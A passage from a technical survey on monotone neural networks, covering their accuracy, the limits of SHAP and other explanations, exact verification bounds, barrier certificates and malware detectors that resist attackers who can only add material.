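| Five existing strict designs | 0.158 to 0.250 | 0.080 to 0.090 | 0.169 to 0.214 |
| Better of the two penalties | 0.154 | 0.109 | 0.138 |
| Generative cost model | 0.096 | 0.074 | 0.090 |

The existing strict designs beat the penalties at the median but did worse than the better penalty at both extremes. Most of them produced quantile curves that were too close together. The generative cost model, the paper's own strict design, did best throughout. It learns a random "cost" and predicts the probability that the monotone features exceed it. This probability cannot fall as the features rise. Even when the rule is correct, enforcing it can therefore reduce accuracy if the architecture is hard to fit.

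### True rules and false ones

A correct rule helps most when data are scarce or noisy, because it rules out some of the noise. Suppose the truth is network B, which equals 2 at x = 1 and 3 at x = 2, but the recorded labels are 3.2 and 2.4. A network that reproduces the labels has a total squared error of 1.2² + 0.6² = 1.8 against the truth. The closest monotone fit to the labels is 2.8 at both points, with an error of 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Whenever the truth is monotone, the monotone fit closest to the labels in squared error is at least as close to the truth as the labels are. With many records at each point, the noise averages out and the benefit shrinks.

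If the true function is not monotone, requiring a monotone network causes errors that more data cannot remove. For example, if the true function is network A, any monotone network is wrong by at least 1 on some input.

Nolte and colleagues illustrate the benefit of monotonicity with noisy data from a monotone function of one input. Their unconstrained networks fit the noise and behaved erratically outside the range of the data, while the monotone ones stayed smooth. The monotone networks' design also limits their slope, so monotonicity may not fully explain the difference.

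Krasnov and colleagues report a much larger gain on monotone polynomials. With six inputs, the median squared error was 0.05 for MKAN and 16,063 for an unconstrained KAN. The unconstrained network had failed completely, since the true values lie between 0 and 1 and always guessing ½ would give a squared error of at most 0.25. The comparison therefore gives little evidence about what monotonicity adds to a network that trains properly.

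There is weaker evidence that false rules do harm on real data. *Learning Monotonic Probabilities* includes a looser version of its model, in which the outcome and the monotone features all tend to rise with a hidden quantity, but the outcome need not rise with the features. The paper says this version beats the strict one on five of six datasets, but its table shows four wins, a tie on Loan Defaulter and a loss on COMPAS. The confidence intervals are clearly separated for three of the wins, but the gains are small. On Adult, for example, the score rose from 0.784 to 0.789. The looser model also has extra components, which could account for some of the improvement.

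The paper's explanation is that real relationships are not always strictly monotone. Its example is body mass index, which is correlated with diabetes but does not necessarily cause it. But requiring predicted risk to rise with body mass index does not harm accuracy if actual risk rises among people who are alike in every other feature the network uses, whether or not body mass index is the cause. If actual risk falls in some such group, the rule forces an error there, even if risk and body mass index rise together in the population as a whole.

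## How do these guarantees compare with explanations of single predictions?

A lender can also examine a network with post-hoc explanations, which give each feature a number for its contribution to a single prediction. These numbers can help an applicant understand a decision, but they can't establish that the network is monotone. Even if a feature appears to help in every explanation an auditor reads, increasing it could still lower the score for other inputs.

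### Gradients, LIME and SHAP

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) divides the common methods into two kinds. Local methods use only the network's behaviour near the input. The simplest is the gradient, the list of slopes ∂f/∂xᵢ at that input. LIME (Ribeiro and colleagues, 2016) evaluates the network at random points around the input, fits a linear model to the outputs and reports its coefficients.

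Other methods compare the input with a background, which is one or more other inputs. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, usually takes its background from the training data. It treats the features as players in a game and divides the prediction among them. For a set S of features, let v(S) be the network's average output when the features in S keep their values from the input and the rest take values from the background. Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026), in *Verified SHAP*, write the SHAP value of feature i, out of n features, as

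φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The second bracket is what feature i adds once the features in S are in place. The weights average this over all the orders in which the features can switch from background to input.

In one example, the score is max(x₁, x₂), where x₁ is income and x₂ is savings, so either a good income or good savings is enough. The applicant has an income of 3 and savings of 2, and the background is a single person with 0 in both.

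| Values taken from the applicant | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Income only | 3 |
| Savings only | 2 |
| Both | 3 |

Income adds 3 if it switches first and 1 if it switches after savings, so its SHAP value is the average, 2. Savings add 2 if they switch first and 0 if they switch after income, so their value is 1. The two values add up to 3, which is the applicant's score minus the background's. This property is called completeness.

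Integrated gradients, another complete method, averages each feature's slope along the straight line from background to input and multiplies the average by the change in that feature. Here it gives income 3 and savings 0, because income is larger than savings all along the line. The gradient at the applicant is 1 for income and 0 for savings. Each of these answers is correct by its own definition, so a reader has to know which definition is in use.

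### Which inputs an explanation covers

A certificate covers every input in a box, while a SHAP value depends on the network's output at no more than m × 2ⁿ inputs, where n is the number of features and m is the number of background points. Two networks that agree at those inputs have the same SHAP values, however much they differ elsewhere. A gradient depends only on the network's behaviour right next to one input.

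With one feature, the SHAP value is the output minus the average output over the background data. As an example, we explain the outputs of network A, ReLU(2x − 4) − ReLU(x), for three applicants with x = 5, 6 and 7, who also serve as the background data. Their average output is 2.

| Income | Output of A | SHAP value | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 6 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 3 | +1 | 1 |

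A falls from 0 to −2 as x goes from 0 to 2, even though every number in the table looks like evidence that a higher income is better.

The SHAP explanations in the table are correct, and A is monotone on the box from 2 to 10. If no applicant has an income below 2, the explanations and the certificate agree, so whether they conflict depends on which inputs matter. But a certificate comes with a stated box, so anyone can see whether an applicant at 1 falls outside it. The three explanations have no stated range, and they don't establish monotonicity even between 5 and 7, because a network with a narrow dip at 5.5 could have exactly the same table.

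Explaining the predictions for more applicants would help. With the same background, the SHAP values at 0, 1 and 2 are −2, −3 and −4, which exposes the fault. But an auditor who searches for a fall by explaining many inputs is testing the network, and testing can miss a fall at inputs the auditor didn't check.

In a COMPAS example from Liu and colleagues, every plot of one person's predicted risk against a single feature rose, but a second record had a higher predicted risk despite being no higher in any monotone feature. The gradient at the first record gives only the slopes of those plots at one point, so it would not have revealed the problem either.

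### When a negative SHAP value disproves monotonicity

SHAP can reveal monotonicity violations that single-feature plots miss, because it changes several features together. The function from the discussion of envelopes is 1 at (0, 0) and 0 at (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Both single-feature plots from (1, 1) are flat. With (0, 0) as the background, each feature has a SHAP value of −½ at (1, 1), which shows that the function decreases.

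This works in general if the background is a single input. When a network is monotone in feature i and the explained input is higher than the background in that feature, every difference v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) is zero or more, so the SHAP value can't be negative. *Explaining Risks* (2025), a paper on financial models, calls this property of single-background SHAP individual monotonicity. A negative exact value therefore shows that the network isn't monotone in feature i. At least one of the differences must be negative, and the two inputs behind that difference are a counterexample pair.

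In the COMPAS case, using the second record as the background would have exposed the violation. The SHAP values would have added up to the first record's predicted risk minus the second's, which is negative, so at least one monotone feature would have had a negative value. But Liu and colleagues found that record by searching for a violation. SHAP values can refute monotonicity if the background happens to be a suitable one, but a lack of negative values does not prove that the network is monotone in the rest of the box.

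### Reading a direction from a SHAP value

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a positive SHAP value does not reliably show that raising the feature would raise the output, although people often read it that way. Networks A and B have the same weights, and they also have the same SHAP value for an applicant at ½ when the background contains seven people at −1 and three at 4.

| Network | Output at ½ | Average background output | SHAP value | Slope at ½ |
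|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| B | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 2 |

A higher income would hurt this applicant under network A and help them under network B, but someone who sees only the SHAP value can't tell which network produced it.

The theorem extends this to every method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. Linear here means that when the model is a sum of one-feature functions, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function. Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any behaviour near the input and any attribution, some piecewise linear model has both. To build it, they keep the behaviour near the input and adjust the model further away until the background average produces the chosen attribution. The background must therefore extend beyond the neighbourhood of the input, and the class of models must be rich enough to allow the adjustment,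 as ReLU networks usually are.

They express the consequence in terms of a test that uses the attribution to decide which of two behaviours a model has, such as rising or falling. The test's specificity is its lowest probability of a correct verdict over all models with the first behaviour, and its sensitivity is the corresponding minimum for the second. The two add up to at most 1, the same total that a coin toss achieves.

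This is a worst case over all models, so it doesn't show how often people go wrong in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues also study an average case, the models axⁿ − x with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. They state that at x = 1 the sign of the attribution disagrees with the sign of the slope at least a quarter of the time, provided the background average of xⁿ is between ½ and 1. That condition is not quite enough, because with n = 2 and 0.9 as the only background point, the signs disagree less than 1% of the time. The claim is correct if the background values also average zero. For example, with the two points −0.8 and 0.8, the signs disagree about 31% of the time.

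Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets. For 20 test inputs per dataset, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in both directions and recorded whether the output was higher on average when the feature was above its original value or below it. They then tried to predict this result from each explanation. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than chance in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data, but no method was clearly better than chance on images.

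SHAP measures a difference from the background and is not meant to show which direction to change a feature. Even for B, which is monotone, an applicant with an income of 1 has a SHAP value of −2 against a background of 3, although a higher income would help. But SHAP does get misread this way: Bilodeau and colleagues cite published work that uses SHAP or integrated gradients to choose which features to adjust.

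Once we have certified that the network is monotone in income, we know which way income moves the output for every applicant in the box. The theorem no longer applies to that question because it relies on models whose output falls as income rises, and the certificate rules those out.

Zero SHAP values are also easier to interpret in a certified network. In a monotone network with a single background input, the differences in the formula all have the same sign, so they can add up to zero only if each one is zero. The output must then be flat between the background value and the applicant's value, with the other features at any of the mixtures in the formula. This inference fails without monotonicity. With 0 as the background, A has a SHAP value of exactly 0 at x = 4, although its output falls to −2 and recovers between 0 and 4. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of cancer trials that treated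 near-zero Shapley values as evidence that an eligibility rule had no effect.

They suggest defining the question and evaluating the model many times. They estimate that, if the output can change by at most one unit per unit of input, about 20,000 evaluations would detect with over 90% sensitivity whether changing ten features by 5% moves the output by more than 1%. The guarantee depends on knowing that limit on the slope, much as LipVor's depends on a Lipschitz constant.

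### SHAP values of a monotone network

Certifying that a network is monotone doesn't guarantee monotone explanations. *Can I Trust the Explanations?* (2023) requires that a monotone feature's attribution not fall when the feature rises and everything else stays fixed. SHAP with a single background input meets this requirement, because raising the feature can't lower any of the differences in the SHAP formula.

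The requirement can fail for a group of features, as *Why Groups Matter* (2024) points out with an example about overdue payments. A small case shows how. Let x₁ and x₂ record whether a borrower has made payments 30 and 60 days late, and let x₃ record a high debt. The predicted risk is

f = min(x₃, max(x₁, x₂)),

so it is high only for someone with a high debt and at least one kind of late payment. This function is monotone in all three features. Take a borrower with x₂ = x₃ = 1 and a background of zeros.

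| x₁ | Risk | 30 days late | 60 days late | Both kinds together | High debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The borrower's payment record has got worse, but the total attribution to late payments has fallen from 1/2 to 1/3. *Why Groups Matter* calls this kind of result absurd. It looks odd in a report to a borrower, but it doesn't violate monotonicity, because the predicted risk hasn't fallen. Debt's share of the attribution has grown because debt now affects the predicted risk in more of the combinations. An auditor who took the falling total as a violation would reject a monotone network.

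Papers on SHAP also use "monotonicity" for a property of the explanation method, which adds to the confusion. In *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021), it means that if a feature adds more in one game than in another, whichever features are already in place, its value can't be smaller in the first game. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) has a similar condition that compares the slopes of two models. The claim that "SHAP satisfies monotonicity" is therefore equally true for A and B.

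### Estimated, exact and manipulated values

The SHAP values above are exact because the examples are tiny. Computing them exactly for general neural networks is #P-hard, which complexity theorists consider even harder than NP-hard, so most software estimates them from a sample.

The errors can be large. Kar, Lorini and Masquelier (2026), in *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models*, studied networks that recognise handwritten digits using on-or-off signals and weights of −1, 0 or 1. They counted a pixel as relevant if its absolute SHAP value exceeded a threshold. On average, 47% of these pixels had no connection to the hidden layer, so they couldn't affect the output.

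| Sample size | Computing time | Relevant pixels with no connection |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4.7 seconds | 57% |
| 100,000 | 38.3 seconds | 46% |
| 1,000,000 | 173.6 seconds | 37% |

The 47% is the average of these three rows. Kar and colleagues attribute this to SHAP treating the network as a black box, but the trend suggests estimation error. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* notes that a feature that never changes the outcome has an exact Shapley value of zero. The result is a good reason to distrust estimates in a problem with 784 pixels, but it is weaker evidence against SHAP with a dozen features, where exact values can often be computed.

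Boetius and colleagues extend that reach with network verification. Their algorithm, VeriSHAP, computes upper and lower bounds on the network's output for a group of feature sets at once. If the resulting bounds on the SHAP value are too loose, it splits the group into sets that contain a chosen feature and sets that don't. Like the exact monotonicity check, VeriSHAP uses branch and bound, but it splits on features instead of hidden units.

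The tests of VeriSHAP used ten inputs per dataset and 100 background points. The standard exact program, which lists every set of features, ran out of memory beyond 2²⁰ sets. VeriSHAP found exact values for up to 2²⁵ sets in about five minutes, and useful bounds for 2⁶⁰ sets in 13 seconds. On three other datasets with fewer than 60 features, it found no tight bounds. The difficulty depends on how close the network is to linear as well as on the number of features.

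Proved values have no sampling error, but they still describe only one input and one background. The values −1, 0 and +1 for network A were exact, but they misled the auditor who relied on them.

A dishonest developer can also build a biased classifier whose explanations hide the bias, as Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019). Both methods evaluate the model at artificial inputs, so a model that treats those inputs differently from real ones can look harmless. Researchers have since looked for defences, for example in *SHLIME* (2025). The trick doesn't work against a certificate inside its box, because the certificate covers artificial and real inputs alike.

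Gradient explanations have a similar weakness, since tiny changes to an input or the weights can alter them drastically. Wicker, Heo and colleagues (2022) address this in *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks* by bounding the gradient over a whole box of inputs, which takes about as much computation as four ordinary evaluations of the network. Their training method was the only one in their comparison that produced networks with certified explanations on all six datasets.

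Bounds of this kind are very close to a monotonicity certificate, which needs only the lower bound on the slope. But Wicker and colleagues want the gradient to change little, whereas monotonicity depends only on its sign. The function −x always decreases, although its gradient is constant. B is monotone even though its gradient jumps between 0, 2 and 1.

They also allow each weight to change by a fixed fraction of its size. Changes of less than 100% don't change any signs, so they can't invalidate a certificate that depends on the signs of the weights.

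### What explanations add to a certificate

A certificate gives the direction of an effect but not its size, so it can't distinguish a score that ignores income from one that depends only on income. The gradient can, because it measures the size of the effect at a given input. For B, it is 2 at x = 0.5 and 1 at x = 2, so a small increase in income raises the score twice as much for the poorer applicant. SHAP adds a comparison with other people. In the example with income and savings, income accounts for 2 of the 3 points by which the applicant's score exceeds the background's. A lender who has to give reasons for refusing one applicant needs this kind of information, which no monotonicity certificate contains.

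Explanations can also help reveal interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on another, although a single list of SHAP values may hide them. At (1, 1), with a background of (0, 0), the functions x₁x₂ and (x₁ + x₂)/2 both give each feature a SHAP value of ½. The outputs used to compute those values differ, since raising one feature from 0 to 1 while the other stays at 0 adds nothing to the product but ½ to the average. Each feature's gradient at (1, 1) also differs, at 1 for the product and ½ for the average.

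*MonoNet* (Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez, 2019) argues that monotonicity itself makes a model easier to understand, because we can reason about one feature without knowing the others. This is true of the direction of a feature's effect, but the size of the effect can still depend on the other features, as it does for x₁x₂ when neither feature is negative.

MonoNet makes the output monotone in the units of a chosen hidden layer instead of the original inputs. The earlier layers are unrestricted, so the model need not be monotone in any of its inputs. On census data with a layer of three such units, it predicted high incomes with 84.3% accuracy, against 82.2% for a decision tree. To find out what one unit meant, Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez ranked the training records by its value and found mostly never-married women at one end and married men at the other. This finding is useful for spotting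 possible bias, but it came from looking at examples.

### Exact explanations for monotone classifiers

One kind of explanation is a sufficient reason, which *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) defines as a set of features that, when fixed at their current values, keep the decision the same whatever values the other features take. A contrastive reason is a set of features that can change the decision if they vary while the rest stay fixed. Unlike a SHAP value, a sufficient reason applies to a whole region of inputs, but that region depends on the person whose decision it explains.

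Such claims usually take a lot of computation to prove. For a general neural network, checking a sufficient reason requires a search over all values of the free features, and finding the smallest one is believed to be harder than NP-complete problems. *Explanations for Monotonic Classifiers* (Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues, 2021) shows that if the classifier is monotone in every feature, the check needs only two evaluations, one with all the free features at their lowest values and one with all of them at their highest. Every other combination gives a result between these two, so if the two decisions are equal, all the others are the same.

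To find a sufficient reason, the algorithm frees one feature at a time:

1. Let the feature range from its lowest to its highest value, along with any features already freed.
2. Evaluate the classifier at the two extremes.
3. If the decisions agree, leave the feature free. If they differ, fix it at its original value and keep it in the explanation.

Their example is a course grade. The final score is either a weighted average of the quiz (30%), exam (60%) and homework (10%) marks or the mark for an optional project, whichever is higher. A score of 9 or more earns an A. One student scored 10 on the quiz, 10 on the exam and 5 on the homework, and did no project.

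| Mark to free | Lowest result | Highest result | Part of the explanation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz | 6.5 (C) | 9.5 (A) | Yes |
| Exam | 3.5 (E) | 9.5 (A) | Yes |
| Homework | 9 (A) | 10 (A) | No |
| Project, with homework still free | 9 (A) | 10 (A) | No |

Eight evaluations prove that full marks in the quiz and exam guarantee an A. Full marks in only one of them would not be enough to guarantee it. In other cases, considering the features in a different order can produce a shorter explanation.

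The algorithm relies completely on monotonicity. Suppose a lender approves applicants when A(x) is at least −1, and incomes run from 0 to 4. A(x) is 0 at both extremes, so the algorithm would report that income is irrelevant and everyone is approved, but an applicant with an income of 2 has an output of −2 and is refused. A certificate of monotonicity for the box rules out such mistakes.

Marques-Silva and colleagues compared their program with Anchor, a popular tool that estimates sufficient reasons by sampling. On a bankruptcy dataset with 39 cases, their program needed 24 evaluations per explanation and Anchor needed 1,217. For 25 of those cases (64.1%), Anchor's explanation failed because some input met its condition but got a different decision from the model. On a diabetes dataset, their program needed 16 evaluations and Anchor needed 2,967, and Anchor's explanations failed for 18.8%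 of the cases. The program's exact explanations were about as short as Anchor's.

The program also worked with a neural network that COMET had made monotone with an envelope. Finding all the explanations for one car took 106 seconds on average. Nearly all of that time went to evaluating the classifier, because each evaluation of an envelope requires a solver. Each car had only two or three explanations, but listing them all can be hard even for a monotone classifier, because there may be a huge number.

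Most credit models are monotone in only some features. The same check still works if the unrestricted features stay fixed. It then identifies which monotone features could change without affecting the decision, but it can't remove any unrestricted features from the explanation.

Solvers can find causal explanations of single predictions without assuming monotonicity, so *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) goes too far in calling it the most important assumption behind computing them. Kar and colleagues found such explanations for networks with negative weights, taking 16 minutes to an hour for each. For their networks with weights of only 0 and 1, the search took three to eight minutes.

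Some of those networks process the image in a single step, which makes them monotone in every pixel. Explaining one of their decisions would take at most two evaluations per pixel, or 1,568 in all. The explanation might be hard to read, though, since those that Kar and colleagues found contained between 98 and 437 pixels.

### Splitting a network into two monotone parts

Even a network that is not monotone can benefit from monotone explanations. Zimmermann and Loho write any trained ReLU network as g − h, where g and h are both monotone and convex. The key step is the identity

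ReLU(a − b) = max(a, b) − b.

The method produces two more non-negative combinations from two existing ones, a and b, so the separation can continue from layer to layer. The network keeps the same predictions and needs no retraining.

For A, the parts can be g = ReLU(2x − 4) and h = ReLU(x). Both are monotone, but A is not, because it falls wherever h rises faster than g, as happens between x = 0 and x = 2. Every ReLU network has such a split, so having one does not show that a network is monotone. The split is meant to separate the evidence for a class from the evidence against it.

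Zimmermann and Loho use the split to make saliency maps, which show the pixels that most affect an image classifier's output. Positive and negative terms no longer cancel after the split, so the slopes of g and h become very large in a deep network. To reduce them, the method subtracts from each slope α times the product of the absolute weight matrices between a layer and the output. This product is the P of the sign test, computed for that part of the network. At α = 0 the slopes are those of the monotone parts, and at α = ½ they are multiples of the original gradient.

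One of their measures is how often the most important pixel lies inside the object. On 566 test images and the image classifier VGG16, their SplitCAM method scored 93.8% and the best existing method 88.7%. On a second classifier, ResNet18, SplitCAM led by only 0.1 percentage points, with 97.2% against 97.1%. Another measure is how far the class score drops when the most important pixels are removed. An existing method did best on this measure for both classifiers, narrowly for VGG16 and clearly for ResNet18.

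It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from monotonicity. In a test of different values of α on VGG16, the simplest of the new maps located the object in 89.8% of images at α = ½ and 95.6% at α = 0.35. At α = 0, where the map uses the raw slopes of the monotone parts, the figure was 40.1%, below the 45.8% for random maps. The best maps therefore mix the monotone parts with the original gradient. The highest scores also come from a version that simplifies the pooling layers. Zimmermann and Loho say this simplification makes the two parts no longer strictly monotone or convex. They outline a similar split for transformers but still list saliency maps for attention, softmax and GELU as an open problem.

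## Does monotonicity make a network easier to verify or harder to attack?

Bounding a monotone network's output over a box of inputs takes very little computation, because the lowest and highest outputs occur at two corners of the box. Monotonicity also prevents an attacker who can only raise the monotone features from lowering the output, but it doesn't give this protection when the attacker can move features both ways. There is little evidence that monotonicity makes language models more robust.

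### Two evaluations give the exact range

Suppose f is monotone in every feature on a box with lowest corner l and highest corner u. Raising features leads from l to any input x in the box, and from x to u, so

f(l) ≤ f(x) ≤ f(u).

Evaluating the network at l and u therefore gives the exact minimum and maximum of its output, however deep or wide the network is. If the output falls as some feature rises, as a score might with debt, we swap that feature's lower and upper limits.

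Because B is certified monotone, its values at the ends of the box from −1 to 3, which are 0 and 4, bound its outputs across the box. If a lender knows only that an applicant's income lies between 2 and 3, it can conclude that the score lies between 3 and 4. Without a certificate, the values at the ends may not bound the outputs. A is 0 at −1 and −1 at 3, but it falls to −2 in between.

Finding the exact range of an ordinary ReLU network takes a hard search, much like checking monotonicity. Once monotonicity is proved on a box, later questions about the range inside that box don't need another such search. Interval arithmetic on B as originally written gives a range of −2 to 6, which is too wide because the method ignores how the two units are related. On the version of B with non-negative weights, ReLU(R(x − 3) + R(x − 1) + 4), it gives the exact range, 0 to 4, because all the units reach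 their upper limits at the top corner of the box and their lower limits at the bottom corner.

If a network is monotone in only some features, we can set those features to their limits, but we still have to search over the others. In the Loan Defaulter data, 5 of the 28 features are monotone, which leaves 23 to search. Classifiers with several outputs are also difficult, because the decision depends on the difference between two outputs, which need not be monotone even if both outputs are.

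### Networks that rise in one copy of the input and fall in another

Differences of monotone functions still allow a weaker version of the shortcut. If f = g − h and both parts are monotone, then on the box from l to u

g(l) − h(u) ≤ f(x) ≤ g(u) − h(l).

The function g(x₁) − h(x₂) rises in x₁, falls in x₂, and equals f(x) when x₁ = x₂ = x. A function f that can be represented this way is called mixed-monotone. The bounds are always correct but may be loose, because they combine extremes of g and h that can occur at different inputs.

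How loose they are depends on the split. A has the obvious split into ReLU(2x − 4) and ReLU(x), of the kind that can also produce saliency maps. On the box from −1 to 3 it gives bounds of −3 and 2, although A only ranges from −2 to 0. A better split puts all the rises in one part and all the falls in the other:

A(x) = ReLU(x − 2) − min(ReLU(x), 2).

The bounds are now −2 and 1. In *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation*, Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff (2026) prove that the gap between the bounds is never smaller than the total of all rises and falls along any path on which no feature decreases, and that some split makes the gap equal to the largest such total. A falls by 2 and rises by 1 along such a path, so the gap of 3 is the smallest possible.

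Their networks compute the difference of two sign-constrained networks. To find a good split, they train with the usual squared error plus β times the gap between the bounds on a small box around each training point. Without this term, the gap on a test function of one input was 82% wider than the range they found by sampling. With β = 0.05, it was 0.4% wider, and the fit was slightly better. Much larger values of β made the bounds exact but flattened the function and hurt the fit.

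The table compares several methods on eight-layer networks for the same one-input function. CROWN bounds each unit with straight lines, and α-CROWN also optimises those lines. Zonotopes are many-sided symmetric shapes that represent how units vary together.

| Method | Gap relative to the sampled range | Time per box (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Two corner evaluations | 1.05 | 0.21 |
| Interval arithmetic | 1.05 | 2.35 |
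| CROWN | 1.26 | 53.8 |
| α-CROWN | 1.002 | 4,330 |
| Zonotopes | 1.44 | 0.69 (0.02 for corner evaluations in the same software) |

Interval arithmetic gives the same bounds as evaluating the corners, as it must when the parts are sign-constrained. The tighter bounds therefore come from the architecture and the training. Evaluating the corners directly only makes the calculation about ten times faster.

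In a separate comparison of corner bounds with zonotope bounds, the tighter method depended on the network's depth. For two-layer networks, the corner bounds were 5.9 times as wide as the sampled range and the zonotope bounds 1.08 times. For eight-layer networks, the corner bounds were tighter, at 1.19 times the sampled range against 1.38 for zonotopes. With 100 inputs, the corner bounds were 1.17 times as wide as the sampled range and the zonotope bounds 360 times, but only two of those inputs had a nonlinear effect.

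The design can make a network less accurate. For the four-layer networks on the one-input function, R², the share of the variance that a network explains, fell from 0.9998 to 0.9895, so the unexplained share grew about fiftyfold. On a model of connected water tanks, R² hardly changed. Fingerhut and colleagues say that the design does not sacrifice accuracy, since R² never fell by more than 0.011, but that is a generous reading of these results. The bounds describe the network, not the physical system it imitates, so any error in the fit carries over to safety claims about that system.

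### Monotone barrier certificates

Corner checks can also prove that a system which changes over time never enters an unsafe state. The standard tool is a barrier certificate, a function V of the system's state with three properties:

- V is at most γ at every initial state.
- V is at least η at every unsafe state.
- If V is at most δ now, it is still at most δ after the next step.

With γ ≤ δ < η, the system starts below δ and can never reach η. The hard part is finding V and checking these conditions at every state, especially if only a simulator of the system is available.

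Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, study systems in which a higher state or input now never leads to a lower state at the next step. They also assume that any state above an unsafe one is unsafe, as with too much traffic on a road or too much of a drug in the blood. Under these assumptions, they prove that the system is safe exactly when it has a monotone barrier certificate.

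A safe system always has such a function V. We can build it from the set of all states that the system can reach, together with every state below one of those. V is 0 in this set and 1 outside it. Moving up from a state can leave the set but never enter it, so V is monotone. The set contains no unsafe state, because a reachable state at or above it would also be unsafe, which is impossible in a safe system. One step from any state in the set leads to a state no higher than some reachable one, so the system never leaves the set.

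With monotonicity, it is then enough to divide the states into boxes and check only the lowest corner a and the highest corner b of each box. The last property holds if V(next state after b) ≤ δ in every box where V(a) ≤ δ, because any other state in such a box leads to a state no higher than the one after b.

Suppose a tank's water level goes from x to x/2 + 1 metres each hour. The level starts at no more than 2 metres, and the tank overflows at 8. V is the level itself, with γ = 2, δ = 3.9 and η = 8, and the boxes end at 2, 4, 8 and 10. Only the boxes from 0 to 2 and from 2 to 4 have a lowest corner below 3.9. A level of 2 stays at 2, and one of 4 falls to 3, so two runs of the simulator prove that the tank never overflows.

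Alavi and colleagues find V for larger systems by training a monotone network whose output is the minimum of the outputs of several smaller networks. One of these receives the largest of the state's coordinates, and each of the others receives the largest of several non-negative weighted sums. The training loss adds up the violations of the corner conditions, so a loss of zero is a proof. Training may never reach zero, in which case the algorithm splits boxes and tries again. It can also look K steps ahead instead of one, which often allows larger boxes.

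| System | States | Simulator samples | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interacting populations | 2,000 | 2,301 | 62 |
| Traffic on a motorway | 1,000 | 151,001 | 542 |
| Oscillators, all connected | 9,000 | 9,007 | 396 |
| Oscillators connected like a power grid | 13,659 | 13,666 | 787 |
| Ribosomes moving along a strand of RNA | 1,000 | 16,001 | 14,113 |

Two existing methods failed on all of these. The one that searches for counterexamples did not finish within 12 hours, and the one that relies on Lipschitz constants ran out of memory. On a population model with two states, they took 48 and 86 seconds, compared with 5 for the monotone method, and neither finished with three states.

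Neither competing method uses monotonicity, so the comparison mostly measures the benefit of assuming it. A single simulation would be a more informative baseline. In a monotone system, the run that starts from the highest initial state and always receives the highest disturbance stays at or above every other run. If that run is safe for K steps and ends no higher than it began, then it and all other runs are safe forever. For the tank, one step is enough to show this, because the state goes from 2 to 2. When the inputs are controls instead of disturbances, always choosing the lowest setting gives the lowest states, which are also the safest. It is unclear how many of the benchmarks need a learned certificate.

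The number of samples grows only in proportion to the number of states if the number of boxes stays fixed, which is a strong condition. In a traffic model with just two states and K = 1, the method failed with four boxes and eventually needed 103,000. The motorway model with 1,000 states needed a K of 50,000. The choice of network also mattered. Neither an ordinary network with non-negative weights nor a classical min-max network succeeded on the traffic and population models within 12 hours.

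The proof also assumes that the system is monotone, which is usually known from the physics. For systems that are not monotone, one option is to separate rising from falling effects, as in mixed-monotone networks, which gives a larger, monotone system. In their other 2026 paper, Alavi and colleagues divide a system into monotone parts, certify each part separately and combine the results with a condition on how the parts are connected. This method covers, for example, every system in which the direction of one variable's effect on another never changes.

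### Malware detectors and attackers who can only add

Someone who writes malicious software (malware) wants a detector to classify it as harmless, but the program still has to work. Removing part of a program may break it, whereas adding unused material is easy. Many detectors describe a file by features that are 1 if the file contains something and 0 if it does not, so adding material can only turn zeros into ones. If the detector's score is monotone in these features, additions cannot lower it, so even an attacker who knows every weight cannot make a detected file pass as harmless by adding material.

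The drawback is that the detector can't use evidence that a file is harmless. In a linear detector with non-negative weights, the lowest weight a feature typical of harmless files can get is zero.

Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, applied the idea to boosted decision trees, using more than a million Windows programs. Most of their work went into choosing the features. They kept features that an attacker can easily change in at most one direction, and dropped those that are easy to change in both, such as the network addresses that a program contacts. They had to invert some features. For example, a trusted digital signature suggests that a file is harmless, and it is easy to remove but hard to obtain, so the feature is 1 when the signature is missing.

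Averaged over five test periods, the monotone detector caught 61.9% of malware at a false-alarm rate of 1.0%, while an ordinary one caught 74.6% at 0.9%. Incer and colleagues call the difference of about 13 points the cost of security. But the ordinary detector also had about twice as many features, and the experiment does not separate the effect of monotonicity from the effect of having fewer features.

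Two papers from June 2018 used neural networks with non-negative weights. *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, by Fleshman, Raff and colleagues, tested MalConv, which reads a file's raw bytes, and simpler detectors for malware and spam. *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions*, by Kouzemtchenko, used about 129,000 Android apps. Each pair of figures gives the ordinary detector first.

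| Detector | Successful evasion by adding | Performance without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 95.4% → 0.6% | Accuracy 94.1% → 89.4% |
| Short byte sequences | 100% → 0% | Accuracy 95.5% → 91.1% |
| Spam, 2006 data | 100% → 0% | Accuracy 96.5% → 82.6% |
| Spam, 2007 data | 100% → 0% | Accuracy 99.7% → 93.6% |
| Android apps | 96.7% → 0% | False alarms 0.21% → 0.75%, missed malware 6.29% in both |

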